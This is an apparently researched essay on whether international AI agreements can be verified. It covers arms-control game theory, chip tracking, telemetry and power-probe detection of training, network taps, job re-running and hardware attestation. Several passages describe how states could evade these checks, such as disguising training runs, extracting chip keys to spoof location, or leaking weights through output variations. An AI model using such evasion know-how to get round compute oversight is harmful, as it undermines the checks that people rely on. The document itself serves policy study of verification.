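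An unverified declaration is dangerous mainly when it makes a government less vigilant. A careful government would keep spying and test the declaration against what it learns, and would still be better informed than if it had no declaration at all. But few states would give up a weapon because of a declaration they couldn't verify. They would need verification before accepting serious limits, and that process exposes secrets.

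### Why states seldom limit their weapons

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could all save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could open its bases and factories to prove that it was not cheating.

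Their explanation is that an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the bargain. If satellites and spies alone reveal enough, states can do without inspectors. But if the least monitoring that deters cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

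Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and an agreement that proved it would have spared Iraq and the United States a war. But the office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents plot against him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have endangered his life, so he obstructed them. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

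Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks had run very low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low they were, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

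In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded it could not accept such inspections on its own soil. Negotiators later designed narrower checks, including a factory-gate sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987.

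By this reasoning, agreement is hardest when forbidden and permitted activities look alike and take place alongside other secret work, as is largely true of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general but has a better chance for superintelligence, because developing it would need the very largest data centres, which states could keep separate from their military computing. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests making military models clearly different from civilian ones, which would be hard for armed forces that adapt commercial models. A treaty on AI use faces the harder problem, because an inspector can't confirm what an intelligence agency's model does without learning what the agency does.

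### Is monitoring really the obstacle?

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this figure doesn't measure what share of failed negotiations the theory explains. In the case of the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections largely because they had decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, and little of military value. Better inspection methods arrived together with a change of political outlook, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

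In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in one country makes others less sure of its intentions. Enemies who had assumed it would cheat may then risk an agreement, with intrusive monitoring as insurance, while states that used to trust it may want a written agreement with light reporting. If she is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an AI treaty possible without any new technology.

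Other scholars doubt that monitoring comes first. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) starts by asking why adversaries negotiate at all. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists gaining an advantage as one of states' aims. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible.

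How much monitoring is enough is also partly a political choice. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

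### A treaty in numbers

The two requirements can conflict, as in a simple example where two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 2 if both race and 3 if both hold back. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, because its rival then retaliates. Inspectors detect cheating with probability p. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by c, which includes both money and lost secrets.

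A cheat can expect 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 − 3p. A state that complies gets 3. Both pay c, so it makes no difference to this choice, and complying is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 4 − 3p, which means p ≥ 1/3.

A state gets 3 − c from joining the treaty and 2 from racing, so it will join only if c is at most 1.

Let s be how intrusive the inspections are, from 0 for no access to 1 for complete access, and suppose p = s. If c = 2s, the treaty works for any s between 1/3 and 1/2. At s = 0.4, monitoring takes 0.8 from each state and leaves it with 2.2, slightly more than it gets from racing. If inspections expose twice as much, so that c = 4s, the states will accept an s of at most 1/4, which is too low to deter cheating, so no treaty works.

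The two states could lose different amounts. Suppose an open society loses 2s and a closed one 4s. If s is at its minimum of 1/3, the treaty gives the open state a net gain of 1/3 and the closed state a net loss of 1/3. The open state could pay the closed one to join, but covering that loss would use up its entire gain.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar detection rate with a much more detailed model of a pause in AI development, in which a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so including the harm from lost secrets would make agreement harder. But in both models, a state that cheats anyway will escape detection about two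 times in three.

### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Detection needed (p) | Highest acceptable cost (c) | Workable s if c = 2s | Workable s if c = 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.5 | None |
| Detected cheating pays 2, the same as racing | 0.5 | 1 | Only 0.5 | None |
| Undetected cheating pays 10 | 0.78 | 1 | None | None |
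| Racing pays only 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state one time in ten | 0.4 | 0.8 | Only 0.4 | None |
| Satellites already detect 20% of cheating (p = 0.2 + s) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.13 to 0.5 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Disclosure without limits: complying pays 2.5, undetected cheating 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Only 0.25 | None |

The penalty matters because detection alone deters nobody. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers detection but leaves open how to respond to a violation. The prize matters even more, because a state that believes a secret lead in AI would be decisive might value it at 10 or higher. Inspectors would then need at least a 78% chance of catching that state.

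States that fear the race itself have less reason to cheat on the treaty. The original example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, unless someone is monitoring it. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and *The Manhattan Trap* both reject that description. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that a rational state would cheat only if it believed the other was cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 2.5 instead of 4 in the example, each state would do better by complying as long as the other did, and monitoring would be needed only to reassure each that the other was complying. But this depends on both governments sharing the fear. It also has little bearing on ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence reports, which no government fears in the same way.

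The last row is the closest to a treaty on AI use. A treaty that requires disclosure but sets no limits saves states less than one that restrains them, so they will accept less intrusion in return. They also gain less by cheating, but the margin in this example is still very thin.

Checks that reveal less can make a failing treaty work by lowering c. If they cut c from 4s to 2s, the original example would work again. But a check that halves both the secrets exposed and the chance of catching a cheat doesn't help, because the treaty works only if c is no more than three times p. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the overall p is roughly that of the weakest check, since a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. For example, excellent monitoring of chips achieves little if a state can rent computing power abroad unnoticed.

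A third party could inspect both states and report only whether each is complying. Both would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspectors in Iraq is a reason not to. Technical checks could instead answer a single question and hide everything else, though *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley notes that an analyst who combines a series of bare compliance reports with power use and hiring records might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state also has to consider what future AI could extract from data that its rival stores today. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible for frontier computing against a determined government.

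## Can inspectors tell what AI chips are being used for?

Inspectors could learn a good deal about a rival's AI chips without reading the models on them. A chip appears in a factory's shipping records, responds to signals over the internet, draws power in patterns that depend on what it is doing, and produces results that someone else can try to reproduce. At best, this evidence shows whether a chip was training a model, running one or doing something else, and that the operator described the job correctly, but it does not show the purpose of the job.

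Two reports cover most of the methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the United States and China checking on each other, with each willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table is ordered by stage, from the chip's manufacture to the individual jobs it runs.

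| Step | What it can detect | Access needed | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Factories, sellers, customs | Resale, smuggling and older chips | Private estimates; no international count |
| Registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Owners' declarations | Owners can leave chips out | Feasible within a year |
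| Location check | Chips that have left their region | Software on the chip | Theft of the chip's secret key | First commercial versions |
| Site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Entry to the building | Covers known sites only | Feasible now |
| Power and network measurement | The broad type of workload; data leaving the site | Sensors on chips and cables | Disguised work | Laboratory tests and designs |
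| Re-running jobs | False descriptions of declared jobs | Code, data and saved model states | Misses undeclared jobs | Tests on small models |
| Attestation | Which program and model a chip ran | Trusted security features in or beside the chip | Stolen keys and back doors | On sale, but doubtful against states |

### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors would find it easiest to start with new chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An inspector at each plant could record serial numbers and later match them against deliveries. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, such a system is technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production at any plant they could not track. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this.

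Older chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, and it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

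Inspectors can also lose track of a chip in sales records, because a server maker, a distributor and a reseller may all handle it before it reaches its user. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The figure is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from just over ten schemes that investigators have exposed. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that searches public records, found evidence of diverted chips in six months of government documents and thinks its count almost certainly understates the total.

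A registry would require every owner to report how many chips it has and where they are, and to update the entry when it sells any. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and possible in under a year. Inspectors would mainly compare the registry with the factories' figures. If the factories shipped two million chips to a country and its owners registered 1.9 million, inspectors would know that 100,000 were missing, but not where they were.

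### Where is the chip?

Inspectors can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Frankfurt after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A cheat can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light in the cable. The method can therefore confirm the chip's region but not its building, and a slow reply proves very little.

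*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that software alone could verify chips' locations in the near future at fairly low cost. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since compared five kinds of location check, including video calls and inspections by post. Only in-person visits and timed signals met all their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET recommends timed signals backed up by a small number of inspections.

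One of the first products is an optional service that Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has been building for data centre operators. Nvidia presents it as a way to monitor the health of a company's chips, but it can also estimate their location by communicating with Nvidia's servers, and it will work first on the Blackwell generation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. In March 2026 the American chip industry's association called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports a bill to require tracking, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but he has nothing in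 writing.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic than CSET and think secure on-chip location checks are at least two years away. The difference is probably that CSET was studying smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart were worried about governments, which a treaty between great powers would also have to guard against. A government that owns the chips can open them in a laboratory and might extract the secret key, so that another machine could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand a determined state.

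### Inspecting declared sites and finding the others

Until chips can report their location reliably, inspectors have to check them in person. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they could start now by counting chips, comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the registry, and leaving cameras and perimeter controls in place between visits. This takes many people and does not by itself give continuous coverage. A stricter audit would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips, and constant monitoring for deception, but specialists consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

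The American bill that Foster supports lists "periodic" audits among the methods a regulator could choose. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date of an audit can remove whatever it wants to hide. In November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

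Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and the difficulty depends mostly on its size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out beside a fairly small building. One program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

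Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods can usually find sites of 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them, but might miss even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if somebody does. The estimate rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

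### What could hidden chips do?

A comparison with a declared site shows how much this gap matters. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a declared data centre with 100,000 chips performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A secret site with 1,000 of the same chips manages 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. To complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it needs

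10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

The secret project would take more than nine months to do about a thirtieth of what the declared site does in three months. That leaves time for an employee to reveal it. But the answer depends heavily on the limit that the treaty sets. *How to Catch a GPU* reviews proposals with very different limits. One bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two others ban it above 10²⁷. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest, with a limit of 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model.

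| Limit | Time for 1,000 hidden chips | Time for 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years |

The calculation leaves out improvements in training methods, which would cut the 290 days to 97 after one year and 32 after two if the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year. It also assumes the state has only one hidden site. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several sites, so ten secret sites with 1,000 chips each might come close to the figures in the right-hand column. But a secret project would probably have older chips and more breakdowns than the calculation assumes.

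For a treaty on AI use, the biggest omission is inference. At the same 40% efficiency, which is generous for inference, 1,000 hidden chips running the imaginary model with 500 billion weights could process 400,000 tokens a second, or roughly 50 million pages of text a day. An intelligence service could do a lot with that without training anything. On secret research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that inference takes relatively few chips and that checks on monitored chips reveal nothing about small sites outside the system.

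A cheater could also hide a forbidden run at a declared site. One per cent of the declared site's work over 90 days is 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP there, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator logs every job, inspectors test the log, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

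### Telling training from inference

Training a model differs physically from running it, which is called inference. During inference, a chip makes one pass through the model's weights for each step. Training adds a second pass, which takes about twice as much computation, to work out how each weight should change. The chip then updates the weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its power draw.

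In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) taught a program to recognise training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The program classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly, and wrongly reported training in 3.06% of those that contained none. Collecting the readings adds almost nothing to the running time, whereas an earlier method that inspected the chip's calculations in more detail added at least 1,200%.

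The researchers then tried to fool the program over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. It always recognised disguises it had encountered before. In the hardest test, someone who had studied an earlier version of the program designed new disguises, and it caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised jobs. It did much better when jobs were spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6% of the disguised ones. This is encouraging because any large training run needs many chips.

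The false alarms could still be a serious burden. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site are secretly training and the rest are doing permitted work. At the laboratory rates, one round of checks flags about 990 of the chips that are training and about 3,000 of the others, so about three in four alarms are false. Repeating the check would remove many of them if the errors were random, but a permitted job that resembles training would probably set off the alarm each time. Inspectors could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real violations.

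All these results assume the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the chip's software could report invented figures or replay old ones, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need protected sensors, signed messages and monitoring software that nobody could replace. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by using a probe that an inspector could own. They clamped it around a chip's power cables and measured the current ten million times a second. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

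Disguising the training again lowered the detection rate. For three of the four disguises tested, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had not seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, rising to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at that weakness. Inspectors would not have such a rule for a disguise they had not anticipated. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so even a successful cheat would need more chips or more time. All the recordings came from a single H200, and nobody has shown that the probe works across a data centre. Inspectors would also need physical access, probably all the time.

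Scher and Thiergart expected this sort of classification to be difficult against a state unless inspectors could see some of the code for a while to learn what normal work looks like. The 2026 tests suggest they were somewhat too pessimistic about the technique, though the people trying to cheat in those tests were a few researchers, not a government.

### Limits and taps on the network

Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in limiting what chips can do. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the group sends out about 8 megabits of plain text a second, so a 10-megabit link is enough to answer users. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights. For the imaginary model with 500 billion weights, a full set of updates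 is about a terabyte and would take nine days to send over that link, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

This requires physical access and monitoring, but inspectors don't need to see the code, and existing equipment needs only small changes. It would be less effective if developers found ways to train with far less communication. A single group of 128 chips could still train a smaller model, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

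A network tap records traffic without restricting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts a tap on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The tap turns the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data and that nobody can use to work out the original. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator must send matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

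Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters in the fibre give each side a copy of the light, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has tampered with the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but have not yet tested one in hardware.

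An operator could still smuggle out some information by hiding it in the slight variations that occur in a model's answers for technical reasons. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, 40 megabits a second could leak this way, enough to send out a terabyte-sized model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The tap also covers only what enters and leaves, so inspectors would need other means to detect secret work whose results stayed in the building.

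### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test an operator's log by rerunning some of the jobs in it. The operator first records each job's code, data and starting point, and seals the records with hashes so that it cannot change them later. The jobs to check are chosen only after this. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for auditing scientific training runs, bases this choice on a random number generated only after the records are sealed, so the person under audit cannot prepare.

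If 1% of the declared jobs are false and inspectors re-check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false job, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total number of jobs barely affects this. At a site with 100,000 equal jobs, the sample is 0.3% of the work. If the site has 100,000 chips, 1,000 chips in a secure facility could repeat the sample from 90 days of work in about 27 days.

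That 95% depends on false jobs being fairly common. If only one job in a thousand is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. An operator might need only one large false job to cheat. Inspectors could respond by sampling chip-hours at random instead of jobs. With 300 checks, a job using 1% of the site's compute would then have a 95% chance of being sampled, even if it were the only false one. The calculation also assumes that re-running a false job always exposes it. If re-runs expose only four in five, the 95% falls to 91%. The sample also includes only jobs that the operator declared.

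A frontier training run is far too large to repeat, so inspectors would have to check short pieces of it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tried this on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. In a run of 200 steps, an inspector who checks 10 at random has a 5% chance of finding a single false step, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. They also tried checking steps with unusual records first. When the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, a setting for how much each step changes the model, this cut audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another. When the trainer had skipped steps, the records looked ordinary and the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. They also chose the size of each sample knowing where the faults were, which a real inspector would not know.

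Re-running a calculation doesn't always give the same answer, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round off long numbers, and different chips round in different ways. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which one Nvidia chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020 for the same calculation, so a mismatch does not by itself prove cheating. There are two ways to deal with this. One is to use fixed equipment, on which Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit for models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The other is to measure how large a difference is normal.

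*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applies the second approach to inference. When the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers to choose the model's tokens, more than 98% of the tokens match. If the operator has secretly substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model, the extra mismatches almost always reveal it within 300 tokens. This could confirm that a declared service runs the model that passed its safety tests. The method adds no overhead for the operator, but the inspector needs a trusted copy of the model.

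Both methods require someone to handle a company's code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore want re-runs done in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they call a tall order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small trusted clusters among the things that still need building.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the model

Hardware attestation would let the chip supply the evidence itself. It works roughly as follows:

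1. As the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is genuine.
2. It loads the program and the model into protected memory, which the machine's owner cannot read, and computes a hash of each.
3. It signs the hashes with its secret key, together with a fresh random number from the inspector, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the declaration.

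Suppose a government declares that its tax office uses only version 4 of a model, and that version 4 passed a test in May. If the hash from the test matches the hash from the tax office's chips, the inspector knows that the chips are running the model that was tested, though not whether the test was any good. The weights and the taxpayers' files stay encrypted throughout.

Attestation is already a commercial product, and Nvidia (2026) publishes licence terms for it. Banks and hospitals can use it to keep their data private from a cloud company. Using it to verify a treaty would be harder, because the inspected party may be a state with physical access to the chip, and the chip's designer may be a company from a rival state. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain back doors for the United States, according to The Decoder, and Nvidia denies that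 they do. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

A separate security device beside the chip might be easier for both sides to accept. It could sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it, and store snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. Because the device can be much simpler than an AI chip, experts from both countries could examine its design, and technicians could add it to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test. For a related device that checks location, they estimate about another year to produce and install it on a large scale.

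Zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography, require no trust in the hardware. The operator produces a mathematical proof that it ran a particular calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without learning the inputs. The method is still too slow to be practical. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues collected in 2025, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 41 days.

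### Where the two reports disagree

Both reports say that states could eventually verify an agreement on large-scale AI, but that the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Until then, they would rely more on physical access, since inspectors on site can do much of what the hardware would do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts more weight on combining methods. It describes six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of each layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But the report expects that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers solve a list of problems.

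They also differ on scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only sites with thousands of chips, which exempts universities and small firms from inspection. Scher and Thiergart fear that several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together, so they think inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites. The calculation with 1,000 hidden chips supports their concern if the treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, but offers little support if the limit is 10²⁷.

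Researchers also disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, because they have worked in other fields and can test almost any claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* agrees that they are simple and could start soon, but calls their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A forbidden training run on 100,000 chips would involve hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. A site with 1,000 chips might need only a few dozen people, whom a security service could choose for their loyalty. Satellites and power records are also likely to miss a site of that size.

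## Can anyone check what a government says it uses AI for?

Checks on chips can show what kind of computing job ran, but not its purpose, which depends on who reads the output and what they do with it. The hardware holds no record of either.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) can require a department to disclose software for one use but not another. A department need not disclose software that turns handwriting into text if it uses the software only to digitise documents for an archive, but it must disclose the same software if it uses it on application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting could lose out. An inspector who examined only the software could not tell which way the department was using it.

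### What a usage log would prove

Suppose a health ministry declares that it uses an AI model only to summarise hospital notes. Its server log for one day shows 40,000 requests, each with about 1,500 tokens of input and 150 of output, or 66 million tokens in all. Suppose the server's chips sign the log and the signatures are valid.

| Question | Does the log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which model ran, where and when? | Yes |
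| How much work did it do? | Yes, 66 million tokens |
| Was the input hospital notes? | Only if inspectors read the text, which contains patients' secrets |
| Who used the summaries, and for what? | No |
| Did another copy of the model run elsewhere? | No |

The log could expose a crude lie. If the hospitals wrote 38,000 notes that day and the server handled four million requests, the ministry was clearly doing something else as well. But 2,000 extra requests wouldn't prove that, since doctors may have run some notes twice.

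Reading the text would not show what it was used for either. A summary of a man's gunshot wound that includes his address is useful to his doctor and to an intelligence officer looking for enemy fighters. If the air force later chose targets from a list of such patients, the hospital's log would not change, and every entry would still be true.

The ministry's model could also run on a machine that keeps no log. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that free tools let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where any monitoring in the cloud can't detect them. An office that copied the weights onto a computer with no network connection would also avoid the network taps.

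Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on what governments declare. Several democracies already require or encourage their agencies to disclose AI uses, and auditors have checked some of these disclosures.

### What American agencies leave out

Federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since a presidential order of December 2020, which Congress later turned into law. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, 69% more than the year before. The total is a poor guide to how much AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

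Between April 2024 and March 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the AI inventory of the tax agency, the IRS. The auditors checked whether entries were complete and dates consistent, searched documents for AI missing from the inventory, and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, 65 of which it could withhold from the public as sensitive or as exempt research. The auditors found at least one fault in 62 entries, such as a missing description of the expected benefit.

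The auditors also found AI that the IRS had not listed. Its criminal investigators used several tools to gather online information for their cases, and a contractor, ID.me, used AI to check taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The investigators said that the guidance on commercial tools had been unclear, and that listing theirs might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. An outsider could not easily tell which of the investigators' two reasons mattered more.

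Some entries were out of date or covered more than one use. The IRS began work on a tool to spot possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. It also built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use the model to select returns for ordinary audits. GAO thought these uses should be listed separately, but the IRS thought one entry was enough. Two rival governments would probably find it even harder to agree on how many uses a model has.

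Other agencies have had problems similar to the IRS's. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO found that only five had given comprehensive information on every use. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

The entries that matter most to the public are often the least complete. Agencies must describe their safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in service in 2025 lacked some of this information. Agencies had also removed the high-risk label from 32 uses since 2024. They justified more than half of these removals by saying that AI was not the "principal basis"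 for the decision.

The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July 2026. It disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in service since June 2025, though its January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. It also moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status and deleted the entries on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

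An accurate entry can also reveal very little. The department describes ELITE, a tool for immigration officers, as a way to "extract accurate addresses and build usable enforcement leads". The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide, which shows that ELITE draws a map of people officers could deport, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable their address is. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* adds that some of the data comes from the health department.

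### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Few departments had taken it seriously before the government made it compulsory for them in February 2024. In a National Audit Office survey of public bodies on their use of AI, only eight of the 32 that replied said they always or usually complied. Computer Weekly reports that the register held seven records at that point.

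By spring 2026 it held 125 records, and the government had met its target of publishing one for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* lists 136 records from 73 public bodies. The spending rules probably help. A team that wants money for a tool covered by the standard must first commit to publishing a record, as a minister explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

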